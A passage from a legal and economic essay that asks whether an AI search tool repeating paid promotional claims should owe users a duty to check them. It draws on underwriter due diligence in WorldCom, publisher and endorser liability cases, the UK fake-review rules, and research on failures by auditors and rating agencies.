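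The banks could not use the lighter test for WorldCom's quarterly figures, which Andersen had reviewed but not audited. Their investigation for the 2001 sale included three telephone calls with the company, one of which Andersen joined, and a review of board minutes, regulatory filings and press releases. The finance chief, Scott Sullivan, told them there was nothing else material to disclose. Several of the banks had recently lowered their internal credit ratings for WorldCom. JPMorgan, which was helping WorldCom sell bonds, had begun buying protection against a default by the company.

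The banks argued that no reasonable investigation could have exposed a fraud that managers were hiding from everyone. This would not have been a defense under Section 11 even if it were true, and it may not have been. In 2002 a member of WorldCom's internal audit team used a new software tool to trace the transfers within hours. The auditor thought this would have taken weeks without the tool and access to the main ledger, but that someone could also have found the fraud by asking for the documents behind the entries.

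### What the banks paid

The banks settled before a jury could decide whether they had investigated reasonably. Citigroup settled before Cote's ruling for $2.575 billion, which also covered fraud claims. After the ruling, thirteen more banks agreed to pay $3.4 billion, according to *Banks pay $3.4bn to settle WorldCom claim*. JPMorgan, the last major bank to settle, accounted for $2 billion of this, Fox News reported. The settlements approved by September 2005 totaled more than $6.1 billion, for about 830,000 people and institutions, according to The Washington Times (2005).

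Bank of America's share was $460.5 million, according to Insurance Journal (2005). Before the 2001 sale, the bank had estimated that a leading role would earn it roughly $2 million to $3 million. The settlements are better evidence of how much the banks feared a trial than of what a jury would have decided.

### From weeks to hours

When McLean decided *BarChris*, underwriters typically had weeks to investigate. In the early 1980s, the SEC allowed large, closely followed companies to use a short registration form that incorporates their existing annual and quarterly reports. It also expanded shelf registration, which lets a company register securities once and sell them in batches over two years. The company can telephone several banks, choose the best offer and sell the securities within hours.

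Underwriters complained that they would be answering for documents that other people had written months earlier. They also feared that companies would not wait for a careful bank if another was willing to do less. The SEC responded with Rule 176 in 1981. It lists circumstances that help to determine whether an investigation was reasonable, including:

- the type of company and the type of security
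- the underwriter's role and the information available to it
- reasonable reliance on people whose jobs should have given them knowledge of the facts
- whether the underwriter had any responsibility for an incorporated document when the company filed it.

Rule 176 does not guarantee that underwriters will avoid liability for the incorporated reports, although some people had wanted it to. A court still has to weigh the circumstances. Several circumstances favored the WorldCom banks, since the company was well established, its bonds were investment grade and many analysts followed it, but Judge Cote still left the decision to a jury.

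The SEC advised underwriters to start earlier. They could read a company's reports as they appeared, follow analysts' research and meet the managers after each set of quarterly results. Companies increasingly named one law firm in advance to represent whichever banks they later chose, so that someone on the underwriters' side already knew the business. The SEC also reminded banks that nobody could force them to go ahead before they had finished checking. In its article on the WorldCom ruling, the law firm Weil quoted the advice to spread the work over time.

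Cote found no sign that the courts had relaxed the standard. The timing and methods of investigation had changed, but the test was still what a prudent person would do in the circumstances. She did not decide whether years of familiarity with a company can replace a fresh investigation, because the banks had not asked her to.

*WorldCom* is also a poor test of the defense under extreme time pressure. The banks worked on the 2001 bonds from April 19 to May 16, almost four weeks, so lack of time hardly explains why they did not investigate more thoroughly. An AI tool has seconds to answer a user, too little time for most investigation. Its operator could still do what the SEC recommended and check common claims in advance.

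### Paper exercise or real inquiry

Partnoy's complaint that the defense rewards procedure fits some of the evidence in *WorldCom*. Before writing its comfort letter for the 2000 bonds, Andersen filled in an eleven-page form with boxes marked "done" and "N/A". It checked both boxes for some tasks. It left one task blank, which was to read the financial statements in the company's draft quarterly report.

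In 2001 a JPMorgan banker and one of the banks' lawyers noticed that Andersen's new letter lacked the usual assurance about accounting rules. A banker at Citigroup's investment bank thought the point was important but advised against being "too vocal" because WorldCom was difficult about it. Cote thought Andersen had probably used the right wording for that type of filing, but the banker had advised caution to avoid annoying a client. JPMorgan's manual correctly warned staff not to take a company's statements at face value.

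Other critics argue that underwriters can no longer do the due diligence the defense requires. Cote quotes an American Bar Association committee that told the SEC in 2001 that underwriters could not meet the standard under modern conditions. The law professor Donald Langevoort saw a strong practical case for excusing them unless they were reckless. Partnoy shares many of these doubts but would hold underwriters liable even when they had been careful. Doubts about the defense therefore do not show whether liability should be lighter or heavier.

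Cote defends the existing law and credits underwriters who took their duties seriously with part of the Securities Act's success. The opinion cites several cases in which real inquiry affected the result. In *Weinberger v. Jackson* (1990), the underwriters won without a trial after holding more than twenty meetings with managers, questioning suppliers, customers and distributors, and following up anything doubtful. In *Feit v. Leasco* (1971), the judge wrote that underwriters must "play devil's advocate", and found that the banks had "just barely" done enough by studying the company's records and questioning its main bank.

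In *Software Toolworks*, a federal appeals case from the 1990s, the court reached different results on two parts of the same underwriters' investigation. After finding a memo suggesting that the company had backdated a contract, the underwriters demanded an explanation from the auditor, obtained written confirmation of particular contracts and consulted other accounting firms. The court held that this was reasonable. But they had done little more than accept the company's assurances about $7 million of late sales, and the court refused to clear them on that issue without a trial.

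These cases are good evidence that judges can tell an investigation from a file of assurances, but weaker evidence of how bankers usually behave, because a court hears about an offering only when something has gone wrong. If a bank asks hard questions and refuses to sell a fraudulent company's bonds, there is no case to report. Cote does not measure how often that happens.

### From a prospectus to an AI answer

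The facts that would have exposed BarChris were in its contracts and minutes, which an AI intermediary could not have seen. The comparison in *WorldCom* needed only the published figures of three companies, and an AI tool can make such comparisons. The rules on red flags are therefore easier to apply to AI than the duty to investigate a company from the inside.

The number of claims is another difficulty. An underwriter can spread the cost of weeks of work over an issue worth millions. If an AI tool repeated 10 million product claims a day and each check cost 2 cents, checking every claim every time would cost $200,000 a day, or $73 million a year. But if those 10 million included only 500,000 different claims, a duty to check each one once a day, rather than in every answer that repeats it, would cost $10,000 a day.

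Here is how the elements of the underwriter's position compare with those of an AI intermediary:

| Element | Underwriter | AI intermediary | Does the match hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interested source | Company wants to sell securities | Maker wants to sell pills | Yes |
| Public trust | Investors rely on the bank's reputation | Users may rely on the tool's | Partly: the operator never agreed to vouch for the pill |
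| Contract with the source | Bank can demand answers before it agrees to sell | None | No: the operator can only omit or qualify the claim |
| Access to records | Contracts, minutes and staff | Published pages and public databases | No |
| Fee | Company pays the bank | Maker pays nothing | No |
| Occasion | One offering, with a fixed text and date | A new answer for each user | No, unless the duty applies to the underlying claim |
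| Volume | One prospectus | Millions of claims | No, though many claims recur |
| Time | Once weeks, now sometimes hours | Seconds | Partly: the operator can check common claims in advance |
| Expert sources | Auditor consents and shares liability | Quoted experts usually do neither | No |
| Official sources | Lighter test for public documents | Tool can cite the same kind of document | Yes |
| Red flags | Cost ratio out of line with competitors' | Trial missing from public registers | Yes |
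| Burden of proof | Bank must prove that it investigated | Operator could keep records of its checks | Yes, if a law imposed the burden |
| Limit on damages | Offering price of the bank's portion | No offering price | No: a new law would need a different limit |

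## Duties already placed on those who publish or approve promotions

Congress made underwriters legally responsible for a company's claims. AI intermediaries have more in common with endorsers, publishers of other people's work, magazines that carry advertisements, and websites that show reviews. Few of these can demand to see a seller's records. How much they must check depends mostly on what they do besides publishing.

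### The mushroom guide

Under American law, publishers have usually had no duty to check their books for dangerous mistakes. (Defamation has its own rules, which protect the people a text describes.) In the Ninth Circuit case *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. They alleged that the book was misleading about how to identify the deadliest species. Putnam had bought finished copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the text.

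The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided for Putnam without a trial. It refused to apply the strict liability that covers defective products, because the ideas in a book are not a product and such liability might deter people from writing about anything risky. It also held that publishers have no duty to investigate the accuracy of their books. The court rejected the readers' argument that Putnam should at least have printed a warning. It said that Putnam could not have known which warnings to give without investigating, and that a general notice that nobody had checked the book was unnecessary because publishers don't guarantee accuracy.

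An AI intermediary would rely on this ruling, but Putnam sold another company's text unchanged, whereas an AI tool writes its own. The court did not decide what an author owes. It accepted that aeronautical charts can be products, since pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software might be another example if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. A tool that calculates a drug dose might fit that description, but an answer recommending a lung pill is closer to written advice.

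### Danger on the face of an advertisement

Publishers have less protection when an advertisement's text shows the danger. In *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune Magazine, Inc* (1992), the magazine had run a classified advertisement headed "GUN FOR HIRE", in which a "professional mercenary" promised privacy and offered to consider all jobs. A man used it to find someone to murder his business partner, Richard Braun. Braun's sons won $4.375 million from the magazine, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the award.

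The Eleventh Circuit started from the usual negligence test, which is the gatekeeper inequality without the term for false alarms. To protect free speech, the court then narrowed the test so that a publisher is liable only if a substantial danger to the public is apparent from the advertisement "on its face", without investigation. One reason for the narrower test was that a magazine gains far less from an advertisement than the advertiser does, so a heavy duty would lead it to reject lawful advertisements. An AI intermediary has even less to gain from repeating the claim about the pill.

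Three years earlier, another appeals court had overturned a $9.4 million verdict against the same magazine over an advertisement that offered former Marines for "high risk assignments". The trial judge had allowed the jury to find liability if a publisher could reasonably have read the advertisement as an offer to commit crimes. The appeals court thought this standard would force publishers to reject every ambiguous advertisement. Even in *Braun*, one of the three judges dissented because he found the advertisement, including the words "gun for hire", ambiguous.

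This rule would not help someone who bought the lung pill, because an article citing a clinical trial does not show on its face that the trial is fictitious. It might help someone an AI tool told to swallow an obvious poison. Whether forty articles with the same winner and the same trial would show the fiction on their face is a harder question, but *Braun* suggests they would not. The sons had evidence that the press had linked earlier advertisements in the magazine to crimes and that investigators had twice contacted its staff, but the jury had to judge the wording of this one advertisement. The *WorldCom* court, by contrast, allowed a comparison with outside information to count as a red flag.

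*Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987) sets out the practical case against a wider duty. A young reader had suffered toxic shock after using tampons advertised in the magazine. The California Court of Appeal declined to create a duty to investigate advertised products, predicting that magazines would need huge staffs to test them and that many would close or become too expensive. This is a good argument against requiring laboratory tests, but it is weaker against requiring a search of a public register of trials.

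The reader in *Seventeen* also argued that the advertisements looked like articles and so implied an endorsement. The judges answered that even a small child could tell the difference. That answer doesn't apply to the lung pill, because the tool puts the maker's claim in its own sentences. According to research cited by Qiu and Mei, users often fail to notice advertising within AI text.

### Lending a good name

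A publisher has a greater duty when it vouches for a product. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), a California Court of Appeal case, a woman bought shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal, slipped on her kitchen floor the same day and was badly hurt. The magazine had stated that it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were "good ones". Its owner, Hearst, allegedly took money for the use of the seal and either never examined the shoes or examined them carelessly.

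The California Court of Appeal held that these allegations, if true, could make Hearst liable for negligent misrepresentation. Hearst had "loaned its reputation" to sell the shoes, so it owed buyers ordinary care in deciding which products received the seal. Because Hearst presented itself as a disinterested expert, it could be liable even though it had no contract with the buyer and "good ones" sounded like an opinion. But the court rejected strict liability. The seal implied that somebody had examined samples of the shoe, and an endorser should not have to pay for a manufacturing defect in a single pair.

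The lung-pill answer has some of these features, since it encourages a purchase and comes from a party that seems disinterested. But the AI intermediary receives no fee from the maker and has not claimed to have examined the pill. A company that advertised its answers as independently verified would be much closer to Hearst. This gives operators an awkward incentive to promise less, because doing so can reduce their exposure even if users trust their answers just as much.

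*Hanberry* drew on the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. Section 311 covers physical harm to people who reasonably rely on false information that someone negligently gave them. Negligence includes failing to take reasonable care to check that the information was accurate. Section 552 covers financial loss from false information supplied for others' business transactions. Suppliers who acted in the course of their own business, or had a financial interest, are liable if they did not take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating the information and the other person justifiably relied on it.

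Section 552 generally protects only the people the supplier of information means to guide, or a limited group that it knows the information will reach. This makes it hard to sue anyone who publishes to the general public. *Winter* cites cases in which investors failed to recover from Standard & Poor's and from the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal* over inaccurate financial information. An AI tool writes its answer for one person who has just explained what they want to know, which is arguably a stronger basis for a duty than a newspaper's relationship with its readers. But the rule fits investment advice better than the lung pill, because someone buying the pill for personal use may not be making a "business transaction".

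The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, last revised its Endorsement Guides in 2023. Under the Guides, endorsers can be liable for claims they know or should know are deceptive, and they must disclose any connection with the seller that the audience would not expect, such as payment. Advertising agencies and review brokers can also be liable for their part, so the agency behind the forty articles could be too. But the Guides apply only to promotional messages. Someone who buys dog food with their own money and praises it online is not making an endorsement under the Guides, and an AI tool with no link to the pill's maker probably isn't either.

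### Taking money and giving approval

People who are paid to promote something often have a duty to disclose the payment rather than to check the claim. Section 17(b) of the US Securities Act of 1933 applies to anyone who publicizes a security in return for payment from its issuer, an underwriter or a dealer. They must disclose the payment and its amount, even if everything they write is true. In 2022 Kim Kardashian agreed to pay $1.26 million to settle charges that she had promoted a crypto token on Instagram without disclosing her $250,000 fee.

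An AI summary could omit such a disclosure. Suppose a newsletter praises a small mining company and states in its last line that the company paid $20,000 for the article. An AI tool might repeat the praise accurately but leave out that line. The user would then not learn about the payment, even though the newsletter has complied with Section 17(b) and the AI intermediary has not broken it, because nobody paid the intermediary.

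China has a broader disclosure rule. Tang and colleagues explain that its Advertising Law requires advertising to be identifiable, and that a 2024 enforcement guide applies this to online content that promotes goods without an advertising label. If GEO vendors complied, an AI tool could read the label and discount the article. The law also makes the publisher jointly liable with the advertiser when a false advertisement for a product that affects life or health harms consumers. For other products, the publisher is jointly liable only if it knew or should have known that the advertisement was false. These provisions concern publishers that carry advertisements for a client, but the pill's maker never hired the AI intermediary.

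The UK comes closest to a duty to check someone else's promotion in advance. Under Section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a business not authorized by the financial regulator cannot invite the public to invest unless an authorized firm approves the content or an exemption applies. Before approving a promotion, the firm must confirm that the promotion meets the regulator's rules, including that it is "fair, clear and not misleading". If the firm later learns that the promotion no longer complies, it must withdraw its approval. Since February 2024, most firms have also needed specific permission to approve promotions for unconnected businesses.

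This works because the promoter has to satisfy the firm to get the approval it needs, whereas the pill's maker needs nobody's approval to appear in an AI answer. The rules exempt "mere conduits" that transmit other people's promotions, but only if they do not select, modify or otherwise control the content, and an AI search tool does all three. An operator whose tool repeated an unapproved investment promotion would therefore have trouble using that exemption, although it could argue that a neutral summary is not an invitation to invest.

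The EU is adding duties for online platforms in its Payment Services Regulation, on which negotiators reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. Payment companies would have to refund victims of certain frauds, and could recover the money from a platform that had been told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. Very large platforms and search engines would also have to check in advance that advertisers of financial services are authorized to offer them, but would not have to check what the advertisements claim. Neither duty applies yet, because the agreement includes a transition period after formal adoption.

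The duty to check seems to increase when a publisher or approver vouches for a claim, or when the danger is visible. *Winter* and *Braun* differ mainly in how visible the danger was, while Hearst and the British firms that approve promotions put their own names behind a claim. Payment has a less consistent effect. *Soldier of Fortune* and *Seventeen* both charged for their advertisements and owed readers very little, whereas Hearst's fee mattered because it came with a seal. By analogy with these rules, an AI intermediary that repeats the lung-pill claim would owe the buyer almost nothing, because it has taken no payment, given no express assurance and seen no obvious danger.

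### The UK's duty to act against fake reviews

A newer British rule requires none of those triggers. Since April 6, 2025, Schedule 20 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* has banned publishing consumer reviews, or information based on them, without taking "reasonable and proportionate steps" to prevent and remove three things:

- fake reviews, which pretend to reflect someone's genuine experience
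- reviews that hide the fact that somebody commissioned them
- false or misleading "consumer review information".

The Act defines consumer review information as anything that is "derived from, or is influenced by, consumer reviews", and publishing as making something available by any means. An AI answer that summarizes reviews fits both definitions on an ordinary reading. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the rule, supports this reading in its guidance for businesses, *Fake reviews* (2025). The guidance lists "overall summaries" as an example of review information and search services as an example of publishers. A publisher that finds fake reviews must also correct any "AI-generated review summaries" based on them.

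Suppose a shop's website shows 60 genuine reviews of a pill, averaging three stars, and 40 fake ones giving five stars each, so the overall rating is 3.8. When the shop removes the fakes, it must lower the rating to 3.0 and rewrite an AI summary that described customers as delighted.

That example concerns a website summarizing its own reviews, which is probably what the CMA had in mind. The guidance does not discuss chatbots that gather opinions from across the web. Collie (2026), in *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews*, also applies the rule to AI summaries, giving the example of a model that distorts reviews because it was trained to emphasize positive ones and play down negative ones. It is harder to say how the rule applies to an accurate summary of reviews that somebody bought.

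The forty articles about the lung pill probably count as consumer reviews. According to the CMA, a review can be a blog post and its writer need not be a consumer, as long as the review is relevant to a decision about a product. The articles are "fake" in the Act's sense only if they are falsely presented as someone's experience, and a ranking based on a clinical trial might not be. But they conceal that the maker paid for them, so they fall into the second category. An answer that recommends the pill because of these articles is then misleading information derived from reviews, and the AI intermediary must show that it took reasonable steps to prevent it.

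Another part of the Schedule could be stricter. It bans publishing review information "in a misleading way", which includes leaving out that somebody commissioned a review, and it does not mention reasonable steps. Read literally, the ban would apply even to an operator that could not have known about the payment. That reading is hard to reconcile with the separate duty to take reasonable steps, which the CMA explains by saying that publishers may carry fake reviews inadvertently. The ban makes more sense when the page discloses the payment and the tool leaves that out, as in the newsletter example.

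The rule also bans agencies from offering services that help businesses commission fake or secretly paid reviews. The guidance gives the example of a search engine optimization firm that generates fake reviews to improve a client's rating. A GEO firm that generates them to improve a client's standing in AI answers would have little basis for claiming that its case is different.

### What counts as a reasonable step

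The CMA expects every publisher to have a clear policy, assess the risk of fake reviews and act on that assessment. Larger risks call for more effort, and a lack of resources does not excuse a publisher from taking effective measures. Publishers cannot rely only on users to report suspicious reviews. They also have to avoid removing genuine reviews, since deleting an honest negative review can mislead people as much as adding a fake positive one.

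Suggested methods include software that looks for networks of reviewers covering the same businesses or sudden bursts of praise. Tang and colleagues used similar signals to find the network of paid accounts. An AI intermediary could run such checks on its index in advance, so they wouldn't delay answers.

Under the guidance, a business that republishes ratings from another company's site can rely on that site's precautions only after examining them and finding reasonable grounds for confidence. If it can't rely on them, it may need to take more significant steps itself. An AI intermediary could therefore give more weight to a review site that verifies purchases than to a platform where anyone can post a "top ten" list. This resembles an underwriter's reliance on an auditor, except that the business has to assess the quality of the other party's checks.

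But this duty mainly concerns where a review came from. If a customer honestly but wrongly believes that the pill cured a cough, their review is genuine and the publisher does not have to remove it. The ban on misleading review information may still apply if an AI tool turns that customer's belief into a statement that the pill works. The duty also does not cover false claims outside consumer reviews, such as a similar claim that may appear in a maker's press release about its trial.

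### Enforcement since April 2025

The CMA gave businesses three months to adjust before it made enforcement a priority. Its *Online consumer reviews* reports that it then examined the websites of more than 100 businesses and wrote to 54 that might not be complying. The CMA looked for published policies on fake and paid reviews, which are easier to inspect than the reviews themselves. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that 90% of the 54 made changes. However, a business can publish a policy without catching any more fake reviews.

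In March 2026 the CMA opened its first group of investigations under the new rule. RPC's *CMA launches 5 x investigations into fake and misleading review practices* (2026) lists five companies, including the car marketplace Autotrader, the review company Feefo and the food delivery service Just Eat. None of the five is primarily an AI search company. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) counts more than £11.8 million in fines between April and October 2026, but this total covers all kinds of consumer cases.

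A regulator with these powers can act without waiting for a buyer to sue. It is less clear whether the CMA will use them against an AI search tool. When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK in November 2026, the CMA (2026) stated that consumer law applies to AI products as it does to other products. It stressed that what people are told about a product when they sign up for it and use it must not mislead them. That plainly covers Meta's description of Muse, but it is open to argument whether it also covers Muse's statements to a user about a third party's pill.

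## What the record of gatekeeper failure shows

A duty to check claims protects people only if gatekeepers carry it out. Auditors, rating agencies and certifiers have had such duties for decades, some by law and some by their own promises, but they have often approved false claims. Researchers studying these failures point to who pays the gatekeeper, how many competitors it has, how freely it can depart from its own rules, and what kind of client seeks its approval.

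### Enron and what one case can prove

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts in off-the-books partnerships. It had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. Many people concluded that Andersen had not wanted to lose such a good client.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. As Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) explain in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the Act put the auditors of public companies under a new oversight body and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audited. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted a rule that companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt one, and companies continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

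The suspicion about Andersen's fees is plausible, but the Enron case alone can't confirm it. Andersen's other clients also paid it, and most of them did not turn out to be frauds. We also can't observe how the Enron audit would have gone if someone else had paid for it. Collecting more scandals would not help much, because they leave out the audits that worked. To separate the effect of the fee from other causes, a researcher needs to compare gatekeepers who judge similar clients but are paid in different ways.

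### When the borrower began to pay

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA down to D for default. Until 1974, the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who used its ratings. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done for four years. A company with a better rating can borrow more cheaply, so S&P now depended on customers who wanted high ratings.

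Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. A recession or a borrower's bad year should affect both agencies' ratings, so a change in the gap between them is more likely to come from the agencies themselves. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors were paying S&P. After S&P began charging issuers instead, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds for which it had more reason to please the issuer, because it could expect a larger fee or the bond's credit quality was low.

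That last detail makes a general change in S&P's methods an unlikely explanation. But the comparison doesn't show which ratings were right. S&P may have been too strict while investors were paying, in which case the switch made its ratings more accurate.

Charging the user removes one conflict of interest but may create another, because investors can also benefit from inflated ratings. Rules often limit how many risky bonds a bank or insurer may hold, so one that wants the higher interest on a risky bond benefits if an agency rates the bond as safe. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields.

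A rating agency can favor a company without receiving more money from it. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's gave more favorable ratings than S&P did to the bonds of companies in which these two shareholders had important investments. The difference was larger where the shareholders had invested more or for longer.

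### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on payment comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the regulator. Auditors needed certification, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their license for false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

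Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of these for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not pick a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
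- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely the readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke. The engineers measured the same chimneys and found 59% of plants over the limit. Auditors had reported 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. If plants had been keeping just within the limit, the engineers' readings would have shown a similar cluster, so the auditors had probably made the numbers up.

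These are the shares of readings within the legal limit for all the pollutants together, worked out from the researchers' estimates:

| | According to the engineers | According to the auditors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
| New system | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

The new system removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest people.

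Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of this, and limiting the influence of the highest readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties. When the regulator acted on a reading above ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings less than 1.5 times the limit.

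Each plant got the whole package, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to copy it. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this part mattered, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who was paid more but never rechecked could keep inventing readings. If auditors were rechecked but not randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients.

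The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and had a benefit of $7,300, but they call both figures tentative. The trial lasted only two years, and the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors in a longer one.

### A third agency in a market of two

Politicians and regulators have often hoped that competition would make rating agencies more careful. S&P and Moody's dominated the American market until a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded through mergers in the late 1990s. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others.

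Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used those differences to study how S&P and Moody's responded. Ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. When Fitch's share was higher by a typical amount (one standard deviation, or 14 percentage points), about one company in five received a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−. When the researchers compared each company only with itself over time and allowed for changes in its finances, the figure fell to one in nine and the statistical evidence was weaker.

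The ratings also became worse at separating safe companies from risky ones, whereas a general rise alone might have been harmless if investors adjusted for it. In one test, junk-rated companies (BB+ or lower) were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies (above BB+) in industries where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

Becker and Milbourn favor the explanation that an agency stays honest to protect its future business, which competition makes less valuable. Partnoy's bank faced the same calculation, since it could profit by using up its reputation for a $5 fee. Becker and Milbourn also considered whether Fitch had grown in industries where defaults were hard to predict. That seems unlikely, because companies' accounts predicted default as well in those industries as elsewhere.

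Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the result. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had also controlled for industry differences, so the dispute is partly about how to control for them. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers governments' ratings from 2000 to 2016. It reports that S&P and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, did.

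Becker and Milbourn cite research in which competition had a better effect, improving the work of equity analysts, who recommend shares. The investors who use the recommendations pay the analysts indirectly and soon discover whether a short-term forecast was right. By contrast, a company pays for its own bond rating, and the bond may not fall due for ten or twenty years.

### Adjustments to the model

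A gatekeeper with a strict written method can still be lenient with a client if its staff may override the method. John Griffin and Dragon Tang tested this in a 2012 paper on 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools many loans or bonds and sells the right to the payments in slices. The safest slice is paid first and can earn an AAA rating. The rating agency's computer model calculated how large this slice could be.

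The agency often allowed a larger AAA slice than its model supported. If the model supported 60% of a $500 million CDO and the agency approved 72%, investors would buy an extra $60 million of debt labeled AAA. CDOs with a smaller AAA slice under the model tended to get larger adjustments, and those with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. Good judgment might justify an adjustment, since no model captures everything, but if the analysts had known something reassuring that the model missed, the CDOs with larger adjustments should not have done worse.

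Griffin and Tang had compared two teams within a rating agency the year before. According to Duflo and colleagues, they found that the team monitoring existing CDOs judged them more accurately than the business-oriented team rating new ones, and that the difference between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. So the agency employed people who could see the problem, but they did not decide the ratings.

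Nobody could have measured these adjustments without the model's own figures to compare with the published ratings.

### Who applies for a seal of trust

Some gatekeepers mislead the public because of who seeks their approval. In the 2000s, many websites displayed seals from organizations such as TRUSTe, which certified their privacy practices. The economist Benjamin Edelman checked certified sites against safety ratings based on automated tests, and reported in 2011 that sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

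Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. The seal attracted worse sites rather than making sites worse, because the sites with the most to gain from a certificate are those that deserve it least. A famous shop has little use for a seal, while a site that plans to misuse its visitors' data needs something to reassure them. If the certifier checks very little, the dishonest sites get certified.

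Suppose that 100 of 1,000 websites are dishonest, and that 30 of these apply for a seal along with 90 honest ones. If the certifier approves every applicant, 25% of the sites with a seal are dishonest (30 of 120), compared with 8% of the sites without one. If it rejects 24 of the 30 dishonest applicants, about 6% of the sites with a seal are dishonest (6 of 96), compared with 10% of the rest. The applicants are the same in both cases, so the difference between a misleading seal and a useful one comes from the certifier's checking.

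Edelman found a similar pattern in search engines, where advertisements tended to lead to less safe sites than the ordinary results for the same search. An advertiser's willingness to pay for a place on the page is no reason to trust its site, though some users might take the search engine's acceptance of the advertisement as a sign of approval.

### The rating agencies refuse to be named

After many highly rated securities defaulted in 2007 and 2008, Congress tried to make rating agencies more careful by making them easier to sue. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 repealed an SEC rule that had let a company print its credit rating in a registration statement without making the agency liable as an expert. After the repeal, the company needed the agency's consent, and an agency that consented would face liability under Section 11, as auditors do.

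The agencies would not consent. S&P, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS withdrew their ratings from offering documents, which held up a sale of securities backed by Ford car loans, according to American Banker's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*. The sellers could not leave the ratings out, because another SEC rule required them to disclose any rating on which the sale of asset-backed securities depended. Hamilton (2011) recounts that the public market for these securities froze on July 22, the day after the Act became law.

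The SEC relented within hours. Cross (2010) announced in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* that SEC staff would let issuers omit ratings from these documents for six months. In November, the staff sent Ford's finance company a replacement letter that extended the relief indefinitely (SEC, 2010).

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office supported the new liability as a "duty of competence" and objected that the SEC was undermining what Congress had decided. According to Hamilton, the office thought the SEC had alternatives, such as recognizing new agencies willing to accept liability. The relief was still in force in January 2022, when Americans for Financial Reform (2022) published a call from ten organizations and individuals to end it.

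Hamdani had predicted that liability could drive honest clients away from a gatekeeper, but in this case the rating agencies themselves withdrew. They could do this because the SEC's own disclosure rule had made their ratings necessary and no other agency was ready to replace them. They also gave up very little, since they continued to rate corporate bonds, for which the SEC had granted no relief, but kept the ratings out of the documents that carried Section 11 liability. Investors kept using the ratings without the protection Congress had intended.

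### Did the threat of lawsuits improve ratings?

Dodd-Frank also increased agencies' liability in ways they could not avoid by refusing consent. Agencies had often argued in court that ratings are opinions, protected as free speech. Under the Act, investors can proceed with a securities fraud suit if they allege facts suggesting that an agency knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation. The Act also gave the SEC wider powers to punish agencies for inaccurate ratings.

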